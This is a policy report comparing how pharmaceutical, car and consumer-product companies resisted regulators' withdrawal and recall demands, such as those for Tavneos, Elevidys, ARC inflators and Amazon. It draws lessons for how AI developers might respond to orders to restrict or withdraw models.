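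The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, recommended revoking the approval in June 2024, and the European Commission did so on 30 August. Advanz went to the EU's General Court, which suspended the revocation within days. To get such a suspension, a company must show that it has an arguable case and that waiting for the full judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The court can also freeze a decision briefly while it considers the application, before it has heard the other side. Advanz's reasons for opposing the revocation remained unclear to Pink Sheet. In late November the court lifted the suspension, and the revocation took effect about 12 weeks late.

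This may be the most useful drug case for AI developers, because a company challenging a European Commission decision under the AI Act would go to the same court. Advanz gained its 12 weeks there even though it did not win the argument.

In the US, advisers voted 13 to 1 in September 2024 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. The FDA refused full approval that November and warned in December of serious liver injuries in patients whose disease was less advanced. It left the accelerated approval in place, and Intercept kept selling the drug. In September 2025 Intercept announced that it would withdraw the drug at the FDA's request. This was another immediate agreement if counted from the public request, but it came a year after the advisers' vote.

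### Elevidys, July 2025

Sarepta's Elevidys is a one-time, $3.2 million gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA widened its approval in June 2024 even though a confirmatory trial had missed its main goal, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys*. By June 2025, two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for such patients.

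On Friday 18 July, after a third patient died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused the same day, saying it saw no new danger for patients who could walk. The FDA publicised the refusal. It also halted several of Sarepta's trials and revoked a designation that would have helped the company develop related products. Sarepta's shares lost more than a third of their value that day.

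On Monday 21 July Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments from the following evening, saying it needed a productive relationship with the FDA. A week later the agency said shipments could resume for patients who could walk. In November the FDA announced that it had approved a label with its most serious type of warning and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. Sarepta said it was planning to study stronger immune suppression for the others (Sarepta, 2025).

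Sarepta refused for three days, then paused all sales of Elevidys for six. It ended up close to its June position of selling only to patients who can walk. The FDA had also shown Sarepta that it could hurt the company's other products without ordering anything about Elevidys. Because Elevidys is a biological product, the FDA can suspend its licence immediately if it finds a danger to health, so a hearing offered less protection than it would for an ordinary drug.

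### Tavneos, 2026

In 2022 Amgen paid $3.7 billion for ChemoCentryx, the developer of Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels. On 16 January 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw the drug. Officials were worried about how ChemoCentryx had re-judged the results of 9 of the 331 patients in the main trial, according to MedPage Today's *FDA vs. Amgen* (2026). Amgen refused on 28 January, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*.

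The FDA opened formal proceedings over Tavneos on 27 April. It alleged that staff who knew which patients had received the drug had manipulated the results to make it look effective, and that the company had not disclosed the original analysis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug* (2026). Officials also cited liver injuries, some of them fatal. The agency said publicly that the drug would stay on the market until the company removed it or the commissioner ordered its removal.

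On 23 July Amgen (2026) asked the FDA to rule in its favour on the documents or else hold a hearing. It said that its analyses showed Tavneos worked, and that patients with severe disease had very few other treatments. The EU revoked its approval of the drug in early August, according to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026).

Amgen filed its case 188 days after the FDA asked it to withdraw Tavneos, and the drug was still on sale. Tavneos earned $459 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *Amgen baulks at FDA request to withdraw Tavneos*, so 188 days at that rate would bring in about $236 million. The true figure may be lower, because doctors could have become wary of the drug, but it is still far more than the legal work is likely to have cost. The 2022 reform does not help the FDA here, because Tavneos had an ordinary approval and Amgen can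 ask for the older, slower kind of hearing.

### What each tactic bought

The table gives the number of days from the regulator's first public or documented demand to the end of supply or, for Avastin, to the end of the approved use.

| Case | Clock starts | First response | Days | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin for breast cancer | Proposal, 16 December 2010 | Contest | 337 | Restriction |
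| Makena | Proposal, 5 October 2020 | Contest | 913 | Withdrawal by the FDA |
| Pepaxto | FDA meeting, 19 October 2021 | Comply, then retract | 3 | Withdrawal; approval ended February 2024 |
| Ocaliva, EU | Revocation, 30 August 2024 | Contest | About 90 | Withdrawal by the Commission |
| Ocaliva, US | Public request, September 2025 | Comply | 0 to agreement | Withdrawal by the company |
| Elevidys | Request, 18 July 2025 | Refuse | 4 | Restriction |
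| Tavneos, US | Request, 16 January 2026 | Refuse, then contest | More than 188 | Undecided when Amgen filed |

The companies drew on six main tactics, usually several at once, so the time each one bought is an estimate.

| Tactic | Clearest case | Time it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding a hearing | Makena | Up to 913 days |
| Seeking a court stay | Ocaliva, EU | About 12 weeks |
| Disputing the evidence | Tavneos | 101 days between the request and the formal proposal |
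| Proposing a narrower use | Elevidys | No delay, but sales to most patients resumed after six days |
| Offering a new trial | Avastin | None beyond the hearing; the trial would have taken at least three years |
| Mobilising patients | Avastin | None that can be separated from the hearing |

Demanding a hearing delayed withdrawal far longer than any other tactic, because a drug stays on sale until the hearing process ends. Companies mostly used that time to make scientific arguments, offer new trials and present patients' testimony. These tactics could have kept a drug on sale longer only by persuading the FDA, and in the two completed hearings they persuaded one of 21 advisers. An AI developer without a procedure that suspends the regulator's demand would have to rely on these weaker tactics or go to court.

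Proposing a narrower use has had mixed results. It failed for Avastin and Makena, where the companies could not identify in advance who would benefit. It worked for Elevidys, where anyone can tell whether a patient can walk, and the liver deaths had occurred among patients who could not. A developer that offers to restrict a model has a better chance if the restriction is as easy to check, such as blocking one feature or one type of customer, and if the harm clearly comes from the uses it blocks.

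### Why these companies fought

All six quick agreements concerned safety. The two longest fights, over Avastin and Makena, were mainly about whether the drug worked. A company can defend a doubtful benefit for years because no trial can prove that a drug helps nobody, whereas each new death makes continued sales harder to justify. Acute harm also seems to explain why Sarepta gave in so fast. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Amgen refused despite reports of fatal liver injuries and Oncopeptides agreed only briefly.

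A drug's share of its maker's revenue does not reliably predict how hard the company will resist a regulator. Tavneos brought in under 2% of Amgen's sales, and Amgen fought. Bextra brought in about 2% of Pfizer's, and Pfizer agreed at once. Elevidys was Sarepta's best-selling product, yet the company held out for only three days. A company that depends on one product has more to defend, but it is also more vulnerable to a falling share price and to a regulator that controls the rest of its pipeline.

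The lack of an alternative treatment fits the cases better as a reason for fighting a withdrawal. Makena was the only approved drug for its purpose. Amgen, Genentech and Sarepta could all point to patients with a grave disease and few other options, whereas patients on Bextra, Darvon or Opana ER could switch to other painkillers. Ocaliva also fits, because the FDA approved two competing drugs for the same disease in the summer of 2024, and Intercept left the market a year later without a public fight. Zelnorm fits less well, since its patients had few good substitutes and Novartis agreed to withdraw it anyway.

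A dozen cases cannot settle which factor matters most, and researchers hear about fights more readily than about private agreements. Still, few companies seem to contest a withdrawal to the end. By Tobolowsky and Butler's count, Pepaxto was only the third accelerated approval the FDA had withdrawn by its own formal decision since the programme began in the early 1990s. Most chatbot users could switch to a competitor within minutes, which should make it easier for AI developers and regulators to agree on a withdrawal. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users can always find some who have no substitute for its model, and it will probably emphasise them when arguing against withdrawal.

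### Did patients lose useful drugs?

The companies' best argument is that a drug can help some patients even when the average result doesn't show it, and that withdrawal takes the drug away from them too. Pazdur accepted that some women might have benefited from Avastin. The objection was that nobody could identify these women beforehand, while every woman who took the drug faced its risks.

Avastin is the strongest example of a company defending a position that other competent experts shared. The EMA looked at largely the same trials and concluded that the drug's benefits with paclitaxel still outweighed its risks (*European Medicines Agency completes its review of Avastin used in breast cancer*). Japan approved the drug for breast cancer two months before Hamburg's decision, and a panel of American breast cancer specialists reaffirmed it as an appropriate treatment. The regulators disagreed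 about how much a delay in tumour growth is worth if patients live no longer, which is partly a question of values.

The argument is weaker for Makena. The larger trial found no effect, and the only support for the higher-risk group came from analyses chosen afterwards. Still, several advisers who voted against the drug said they didn't know whether it worked, and one described the field as "back to square zero". The withdrawal left women at risk of another premature birth with no approved treatment, though the same adviser had argued at the hearing that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work".

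A myeloma specialist quoted by OncLive (2024) about Pepaxto said he always wished for more drugs, since the balance of risk and benefit shifts as patients run out of treatments, but he expected newer therapies to matter much more.

Keeping a drug on sale can also harm patients. During the 913 days of Makena's case, women went on taking a drug with known risks, including blood clots, and no confirmed benefit. Sarepta had the most practical answer. It distinguished the kind of patients who had died from those it wanted to keep treating, and the FDA eventually made the same distinction.

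## Car and consumer product recalls that companies resisted

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and most household goods go on sale without any official check. A regulator that wants such a product recalled has to make its case after people have bought it, much as an AI regulator would. Companies that resisted the two main US agencies, NHTSA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), held out for between 15 days and nine years, and some have still not given in.

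### NHTSA's route to a recall order

NHTSA investigations start with driver complaints, crash reports or petitions. Investigators first open a preliminary evaluation. If the problem looks real, they move to an engineering analysis, in which they test parts and demand documents from the manufacturer. If they conclude that a vehicle or part has a safety defect, they send the company a recall request letter.

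The agency can then publish an initial decision that the defect exists. By law it must invite public comments and let the manufacturer dispute the finding (NHTSA, 2026), and it often also holds a public meeting. If the final decision confirms the defect, the agency must order a recall. A company that ignores the order can expect a lawsuit and fines, but the government must then prove the defect to a judge from scratch. In 1983 it sued General Motors (GM) over the brakes on about 1.1 million cars, and four years later the judge ruled for GM.

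Few disputes get that far. Companies began 997 vehicle and equipment recalls in 2025, and NHTSA had no part in 88% of them, according to *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, a review by the law firm Sidley. The other 12% followed an NHTSA investigation, but the agency ordered none of them. Even when NHTSA has published an initial decision, the company has typically agreed to a recall or some other settlement before the final decision. Only the 12%, along with the investigations that ended without a recall, are relevant to forecasting how companies respond to regulators.

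### Chrysler's Jeeps, 2013

On 3 June 2013, NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million Jeep Grand Cherokees and Libertys. Their fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end crash could rupture them, and the agency linked the design to 51 deaths. Chrysler refused the next day. It argued that the Jeeps had met every safety standard when it built them, and that such fires happened less than once in a million years of vehicle use, about as often as in similar vehicles.

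On 18 June, the deadline for its formal reply, Chrysler agreed to recall 1.56 million of the Jeeps after its chief executive had talked to the transportation secretary and the head of NHTSA. Dealers would fit a trailer hitch, which could absorb some of the force in a low-speed crash. Owners of the remaining 1.2 million got only an inspection. Chrysler continued to deny that any of the vehicles were defective.

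The deal let NHTSA avoid a lawsuit it might have lost, and it let Chrysler pay for bolt-on hitches instead of moving fuel tanks. Owners did less well, since dealers did not start fitting the hitches until about 14 months later. In 2015 the company, by then Fiat Chrysler, accepted a $105 million penalty for mishandling 23 recalls and had to offer many Jeep owners better trade-in terms.

An AI developer could propose a similar bargain, adding filters to some versions of a model but not others. A regulator that doubts its chances in court will be tempted to accept. But a partial offer does not always end the dispute. After Graco left its infant seats out of its February 2014 recall, NHTSA kept pressing, and about five months later the company recalled 1.9 million of them.

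### Airbag inflators: Takata, ARC and DTN

An inflator is the metal canister that produces the gas to fill an airbag. If it bursts, it sprays metal fragments at the driver. NHTSA has confronted three manufacturers over bursting inflators.

Takata, a Japanese airbag supplier, had agreed to recalls in humid parts of the US, where the propellant in its inflators broke down fastest. On 26 November 2014 NHTSA asked for a national recall of its driver-side inflators. Takata refused within a week, disputing the evidence and arguing that the law put the duty to recall on carmakers, not parts suppliers. Honda, its largest customer, extended its own recall nationwide. In February 2015 NHTSA began fining Takata $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate with the investigation. On 18 May, 173 days after the request, Takata signed a consent order, a legally binding negotiated settlement. It conceded that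 the inflators were defective and agreed to recalls then estimated to cover nearly 34 million vehicles.

The daily fine was trivial for a company of that size, so it probably mattered less than the growing death toll and the carmakers' decision to act without Takata. The recalls continue. Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026) reports 28 deaths and at least 400 injuries in the US. The newest recalls, in November 2026, cover a later type of Takata inflator with a drying agent that was supposed to prevent the problem.

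ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company with a Chinese owner, has held out much longer. NHTSA had been investigating its air bag inflators since 2015 and asked for a recall on 27 April 2023. ARC refused on 11 May (ARC Automotive, 2023; Krisher, 2023, *Maker of air bag inflators*). It said that there was no defect, that the agency was relying on a hypothesis, and, like Takata, that NHTSA had no authority over a parts maker.

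NHTSA issued its initial decision in September 2023, and by then put the number of inflators at 52 million. It scheduled a public meeting for 5 October, which it had to hold before going to court (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024 it published a supplemental decision with a fuller explanation. But that December the agency said that comments it had received justified more investigation, and that it would send new questions to ARC and the carmakers (Fortune, 2024). The matter was still pending in spring 2026, three years after the request.

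The dispute is mainly about how rare the ruptures are. NHTSA had found at least nine ruptures that caused injuries, two of them fatal, since 2009, according to Claims Journal (2024). ARC can present nine failures among some 50 million parts as isolated manufacturing errors. The agency can answer that nobody can tell which inflators will burst, and that most never fire, so the risk in a crash is much higher than that ratio suggests. At least a dozen carmakers used the parts and would have paid much of the cost of replacing them, and many objected to the recall. GM, however, recalled almost a million vehicles with ARC inflators in May 2023 while ARC was refusing to act, as a customer of Takata had done when Takata refused.

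A developer whose model fails dangerously but very rarely could make ARC's argument too. The argument would be harder to make if the developer sold the model under its own name, because it couldn't pass responsibility to another company.

NHTSA moved much faster against inflators marked DTN60DB, which repair shops had fitted as cheap replacements after earlier crashes. The marking appears to refer to DTN, a manufacturer in Jilin, China. The agency began its engineering analysis on 21 October 2025, published its initial decision on 2 April 2026 and ordered a recall on 29 April, its first such order in decades. NHTSA's *Final Decision* lists 12 ruptures, which killed ten drivers and severely injured two.

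DTN answered NHTSA's first set of questions but missed the deadline for the second. It then commented that the inflators were probably counterfeit. NHTSA replied that they were defective regardless of who made them. The agency's order bans anyone from selling or importing them and requires every manufacturer and importer to conduct a recall. Sidley suggests that NHTSA moved quickly partly because it did not expect much of a legal fight. The agency's initial and final decisions were about 3,000 words each, compared with 21,000 for the supplemental decision on ARC.

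NHTSA considered a traditional recall unlikely, because smugglers had probably brought the inflators in and nobody had a list of the cars that had them. On 27 August an eleventh driver died, in Dallas, in a Chevrolet Equinox, a model in which these inflators had caused no earlier known deaths, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026). An order to withdraw a foreign developer's open-weight model would have much the same limits, since it would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

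### Tesla's recall by software update

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and keeping distance from other cars under a driver's supervision, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators came to suspect that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, and they gave Tesla their tentative conclusions on 13 October 2023. Tesla said it disagreed with the analysis but decided on 5 December to recall just over two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads.

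Tesla began sending the cars a software update on 12 December, 60 days after NHTSA first presented its conclusions. The update added more prominent alerts and stricter checks on whether the driver was attentive, and owners did not have to visit a dealer. Chrysler's dealers had taken more than a year to begin their repairs.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation of Autopilot, which had identified 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, and immediately opened a new one into whether the update was adequate. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the update, and its early tests had raised doubts. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it.

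Another Tesla recall led to similar doubts. On 25 January 2023 NHTSA asked the company to recall about 363,000 cars with its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, because the system could break traffic rules at intersections. Tesla agreed on 7 February, again while disputing the analysis, and updated the software. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The software had changed a great deal in between, so this doesn't prove that the 2023 update failed, but it does show that a company can formally complete a software recall while the behaviour that prompted it persists or returns.

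Tesla's two software recalls are probably the closest precedents among cars for hosted AI models. Tesla could offer a fix that cost little, reached almost everyone and kept the feature on sale, and it agreed within weeks both times. This supports starting with a high probability that the developer of a hosted model will agree to a partial measure. Tesla's case also suggests that testing whether a software change works can take longer than getting the company to agree to it.

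### How the CPSC gets a recall

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most household goods. A company that learns its product may be dangerous must tell the agency within 24 hours, and staff then negotiate a recall. If the company refuses, the commissioners must vote to file a complaint before the agency can order one. An administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the government, decides the case after a trial-like proceeding. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, and the company can then sue in federal court. Consumer Reports notes that this proceeding can end in a mandatory recall order but often takes years.

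Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act gives the government a faster route, which is to ask a federal court to declare a product "imminently hazardous" and order a recall or other relief, including temporary measures during the case. The CPSC used this power in a case about all-terrain vehicles in 1987 and did not use it again until July 2026.

Another provision, section 6(b), limits what the CPSC can tell the public. Before the agency releases information that identifies a manufacturer, it generally must give the company 15 days to comment and take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. The company can sue to stop the release. The rules are stricter if the company itself reported the problem. The CPSC can shorten the wait if it finds that public health and safety require it, and there are exceptions for products that break a safety rule.

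Consumer advocates call section 6(b) a gag rule. CPSC rejects the term and points to the record number of warnings it has issued without a company's agreement. But many of those warnings concern obscure online sellers, who are unlikely to hire lawyers to block them. A large company can use the same 15 days to negotiate the wording or offer a weaker remedy.

### Peloton's treadmill, 2021

On 17 April 2021 the CPSC told people with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. The agency knew of 39 incidents in which the machine had pulled in children, pets or objects, and one child had died. The same day, Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, and said that customers who followed the safety instructions had no reason to stop.

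Eighteen days later, on 5 May, Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills, which cost more than $4,000 each, and offered full refunds. Its chief executive, John Foley, apologised for the company's first response. The CPSC had not ordered a recall or filed a complaint. But Peloton depended on parents as customers, and they had seen the agency's warning. Any further injury would also have made the company's first response look worse.

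In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for reporting the problem too late. It received its first reports in December 2018 and had more than 150 by the time it told the CPSC in March 2021. According to MSLaw's *Recapping a Busy Few Weeks at the Consumer Product Safety Commission*, another manufacturer, Johnson Health Tech Trading, agreed in 2026 to pay nearly $17 million for similar delays over a treadmill with almost 900 reports of sudden speed changes.

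Companies can lawfully refuse a recall and still pay heavily for hiding evidence of a defect. A developer that has failed to report serious incidents therefore has an extra reason to settle quickly once a regulator asks about its model.

### Zen Magnets and Amazon: two fights through the CPSC's own court

Zen Magnets, a small Colorado company, sold tiny, powerful magnetic balls as a desk toy. Children who swallowed several could suffer severe injuries because the magnets attracted each other through the walls of the gut. The CPSC filed a complaint in August 2012. Zen argued that the magnets were safe for the adults and teenagers it sold them to, and that it warned buyers about the danger.

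In March 2016 the administrative law judge mostly agreed with Zen. The commissioners overruled him in October 2017 and ordered a recall. A federal judge then found that one commissioner had appeared to prejudge the case, but an appeals court reversed that finding in August 2020. Zen recalled about 10 million magnets in August 2021, nine years after the complaint, and the CPSC's announcement mentioned two children's deaths. The maker of a competing product, Buckyballs, had shut down within months of the CPSC's complaint against it, and the agency then took action against its former chief executive personally.

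Zen was a small company, but it fought for nine years. It had few other products to protect and, like Endo with Opana ER, it had a serious argument that the harm came from misuse.

The dispute with Amazon began on 14 July 2021, when the CPSC filed a complaint over faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electric shock, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. RTTNews' *CPSC Sues Amazon To Force It To Recall Dangerous Products* reports that the commissioners approved the complaint by three votes to one. Independent sellers sold the products on Amazon, which stored and delivered them under its Fulfilled by Amazon programme.

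According to CBS News, Amazon did not deny that the products were hazardous. It said it had no legal duty to recall them because it was a logistics provider. It also said it had already told buyers to stop using the products and had refunded them. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the CPSC considered this too weak because the messages left out the word "recall" and gave customers too little reason to return or destroy the goods.

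An administrative law judge ruled that Amazon was a distributor with recall duties, and both sides appealed parts of the decision (Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024)). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) unanimously agreed in July 2024 that Amazon was a distributor. In January 2025 it ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds in the case, which covered more than 400,000 items. Amazon sued in March 2025, arguing among other things that the CPSC's structure was unconstitutional. The two sides discussed a settlement for months, and Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) reported another extension in March 2026.

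On 24 November 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed Amazon's challenge to orders from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to the agency. Amazon said it had already carried out many of the remedies and was reviewing its options (Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026)). Amazon has 60 days from the ruling to appeal.

Amazon spent more than five years contesting a duty that it had partly fulfilled before the case began. It was probably defending its position on the many other products that third parties sell through its warehouses. Cloud companies that host other developers' AI models would have a similar reason to resist. A forecaster should ask whether a request would set a precedent for the company's other products, because a company may resist such a precedent even when the product itself is worth little to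 it.

### Sellers out of the regulator's reach

Some companies never answer when the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission asks for a recall. The agency then warns the public on its own, and consumers usually get no refund. The agency issued 63 warnings in 2024 after companies refused a recall, up from 38 in 2023, according to Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025). Forty-two of the 63 involved a Chinese company, according to California Insider's *Injuries From Recalled Products Hit Highest Level in 8 Years*.

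In *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, Mays (2026) counted 422 recalls and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. That implies that companies refused or did not respond in 119 cases, or 22% of the 541. The share is probably higher among companies that the CPSC had to ask, because companies began some of the 422 recalls on their own initiative.

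A typical case is the Pvauert infant walker, which a Chinese seller offered on Amazon. It can roll off a step, and CPSC knew of three head injuries. The seller had not agreed to a recall when the agency warned parents in September 2026. Some American sellers also refuse. Product Safety Letter lists a Denver company that had not agreed to recall its unstable dressers.

A public warning occasionally persuades a seller to recall a product. Shenzhen Haitan Technology ignored requests to recall its battery chargers, which had caused fires, but agreed to recall 34,600 of them five months after a public warning in July 2024.

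On 22 July 2026 the government took the stronger step of using its emergency power under section 12, for the first time in nearly 40 years. It sued the Chinese manufacturer and seller of Lakkzoom water heaters, metal rods that people put in a bath or bucket. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) says that Americans bought more than 98,000 of them and cites 235 reports of fires since December 2022. In tests out of water, flames escaped from the heaters after about a minute. The government filed the suit more than three years after the first reports.

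Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026) notes that even if the CPSC wins, a recall order might have little practical effect, because it is unclear whether either company has any presence in the US. But the heaters passed through the US warehouses of a major online platform, which a regulator can reach more easily.

*CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the agency should therefore concentrate on the platforms. Platforms can also be slow to act. ITIF says Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, still listed a drill six months after the CPSC warned that it could explode and kill someone. But Amazon's defeat in court strengthens the CPSC's legal position against marketplaces that store and ship goods. For a model from a foreign developer with no local office, the equivalent targets would be app stores, cloud providers and download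 sites.

### First responses and time to remedy

Where no request is documented, the table measures delay from the first public warning or formal step, and it includes any time a company spent without responding. The two fastest reversals came from Chrysler and Peloton, which sold dangerous products to the public under their own names. ARC, whose name few drivers know, has had much less to fear from publicity. A well-known AI developer is more like Chrysler and Peloton in this respect, although Amazon shows that a famous company can still fight for years over a legal principle.

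| Case | Clock starts | First response | Time to removal or remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, Jeep fuel tanks | Request, 3 June 2013 | Refuse | 15 days to agreement; about 14 months to first repairs | Recall of 1.56 million of 2.7 million vehicles |
| Takata inflators | Request, 26 November 2014 | Refuse | 173 days to agreement | National recall under a consent order |
| ARC inflators | Request, 27 April 2023 | Refuse | More than three years | Undecided in spring 2026 |
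| DTN60DB inflators | Initial decision, 2 April 2026 | Contest | 27 days to a ban on sales | Recall order that nobody may be able to carry out |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Request, 25 January 2023 | Comply, while disputing the analysis | 13 days to agreement | Software update |
| Tesla Autopilot | Tentative conclusions, 13 October 2023 | Comply, while disputing the analysis | 60 days to the update | Software update; new investigation of whether it worked |
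| Peloton Tread+ | Public warning, 17 April 2021 | Refuse | 18 days | Recall with refunds; penalty in 2023 |
| Zen Magnets | Complaint, August 2012 | Contest | Nine years | Recall |
| Amazon, third-party goods | Complaint, 14 July 2021 | Partial measure, then contest | 1,959 days to the court ruling | Recall orders upheld; appeal possible |
| Shenzhen Haitan chargers | Public warning, July 2024 | Delay | About five months | Recall |
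| Lakkzoom heaters | Lawsuit and warning, 22 July 2026 | None on record | Unknown | Lawsuit pending in August 2026 |

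## Does the power to order a recall change what companies do?

Peloton and ARC Automotive both refused at first, and neither faced an agency that could quickly order a recall. Companies with and without this threat can be compared at the FDA, which can order recalls of food, medical devices and several other products, but not of most drugs. The power seems to make little difference to the great majority of recalls, which companies start without a formal demand. It seems to matter much more once a company has refused, provided that the FDA formally invokes it.

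### What the FDA can order

FDA's *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) lists most of the agency's recall powers. Nearly all of them are in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act).

| Product | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Food, including pet food and dietary supplements | FD&C Act, section 423, since 2011 |
| Infant formula | FD&C Act, section 412(e) to (g) |
| Medical devices | FD&C Act, section 518(e) |
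| Tobacco products | FD&C Act, section 908(c) |
| Electronic products that emit radiation | FD&C Act, section 535 |
| Controlled substances, such as opioids | FD&C Act, section 569D, since 2018 |
| Cosmetics | FD&C Act, section 611, enacted in 2022 |
| Biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies | Public Health Service Act, section 351(d) |
| Most other prescription and over-the-counter drugs | None |

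*House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal* (Brennan, 2017) reported that the FDA confirmed it could not order drug recalls when Representative Rosa DeLauro introduced a bill to give it that power in February 2017. Industry lobbyists had blocked an earlier attempt in 2012, and a House committee approved another in July 2020, as Pink Sheet's *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs* reported. Congress gave the FDA the power to order recalls of controlled substances a year after the agency had to ask Endo to withdraw its opioid Opana ER. The latest bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7980* (2026), would extend that power to all drugs.

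The FDA can start the slow procedure for withdrawing a drug's approval, or ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. But many products that count as drugs, including homeopathic remedies and most hand sanitisers, never had an individual approval to withdraw. For those, the FDA can only ask the company for a recall, warn the public or go to court.

The recall process for food is different, according to FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024*. The agency must find a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or otherwise breaks the law, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must then give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company doesn't, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately. The FDA can require a recall only after offering the company an informal hearing, to be held within two days of that order.

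Under food law, the order to stop distribution is an interim measure that takes effect before any hearing, so a company gains no sales by demanding one. Covis kept Makena on sale for 913 days because drug law puts the hearing first. The newer cosmetics power follows the food model but allows ten days for the hearing, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FDA Explains Its Mandatory Cosmetics Recall Authority* (2026).

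### Three notices and one order

The FDA first used its power to order food recalls against Kasel Associates Industries, a Denver maker of pet treats. In September 2012, inspectors found salmonella in every finished treat they tested and in 48 of 87 samples from the factory. Kasel recalled some batches that autumn but refused to recall everything it had made between April and September. On 13 February 2013 the FDA sent a formal notice giving the company two business days to say whether it would do so. Kasel announced the wider recall on 19 February, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013).

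USPlabs, a Texas supplement company, came next. Health officials investigating a hepatitis outbreak that began in Hawaii eventually identified 97 patients, 72 of whom reported taking one of the company's OxyElite Pro products. One patient died and at least three received liver transplants. On 11 October 2013 the FDA sent USPlabs a warning letter telling it to stop distributing the supplements because the company had not shown that one of their ingredients was safe. The letter threatened enforcement in general terms. On 6 November the agency sent a formal notice under section 423, and three days later USPlabs recalled the products, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015).

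The only company known to have ignored such a notice is Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas, which sold capsules of kratom, a plant people take as a stimulant or in place of opioids. State and federal officials found salmonella in six samples linked to Triangle during an outbreak that had made at least 87 people ill. The company denied inspectors access to its records, and employees refused to discuss the results. The FDA then issued its first mandatory recall order (Kaur and Ellison, 2018, *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*).

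| Date in 2018 | Step | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 30 March | FDA gives Triangle 24 hours to stop distribution and begin a recall | 0 |
| Saturday 31 March | FDA orders Triangle to stop distribution and offers a hearing | 1 |
| Monday 2 April | Triangle having missed the deadline to ask for a hearing, FDA orders the recall | 3 |
| Tuesday 3 April | FDA announces the order and warns the public | 4 |

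CIFOR's *Kratom Mandatory Recall* (2018), a notice to state food safety officials, gives the date of the recall order. Defying the order exposed Triangle to civil fines and to fees for the FDA's costs. But the FDA's later *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* covers only the order and the public warning, so it is unclear how much kratom Triangle got back. Three days is how long the FDA took to issue the order, so recording it as the time to removal would be a mistake.

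These three cases are nearly all the recorded uses of the power. The FDA's reports to Congress list no use of it for fiscal years 2019 to 2022 or for 2024. Between October 2012 and early May 2015, companies reported 1,557 food recalls, and the agency sent two formal notices.

### Drug companies the FDA could only ask

Drug companies that ignored a recall request took longer to act, and some may never have acted. In January 2017 the FDA announced that it had found inconsistent amounts of belladonna, a toxic plant, in Hyland's homeopathic teething tablets for babies. It said the manufacturer, Standard Homeopathic Company, had not agreed to a recall. The company had stopped selling the tablets in the US the previous autumn, after an earlier FDA warning, but parents still had them at home. It recalled them in April, about eleven weeks after the FDA's announcement. DeLauro introduced her bill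 during those weeks.

On 17 June 2020 the FDA asked Eskbiochem, a Mexican company, to remove hand sanitisers that could contain methanol, which is poisonous. Eskbiochem took no action, and the FDA warned consumers two days after the request. The agency later stopped sanitisers from Mexico at the border unless it had cleared them. This kept out new supplies but did not remove bottles that Americans had already bought.

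Kilitch Healthcare India made eye drops that American chains sold under their own brands. FDA inspectors found insanitary conditions at its factory, and on 25 October 2023 the agency recommended a recall of every batch. Two days later it warned the public and said that CVS, Rite Aid and Target were removing the drops from their shelves. Kilitch recalled them on 15 November, 21 days after the request. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told a House hearing that her agency lacked mandatory recall power, according to *FDA official laments to Congress* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a trade group that wants more drugs made in the US.

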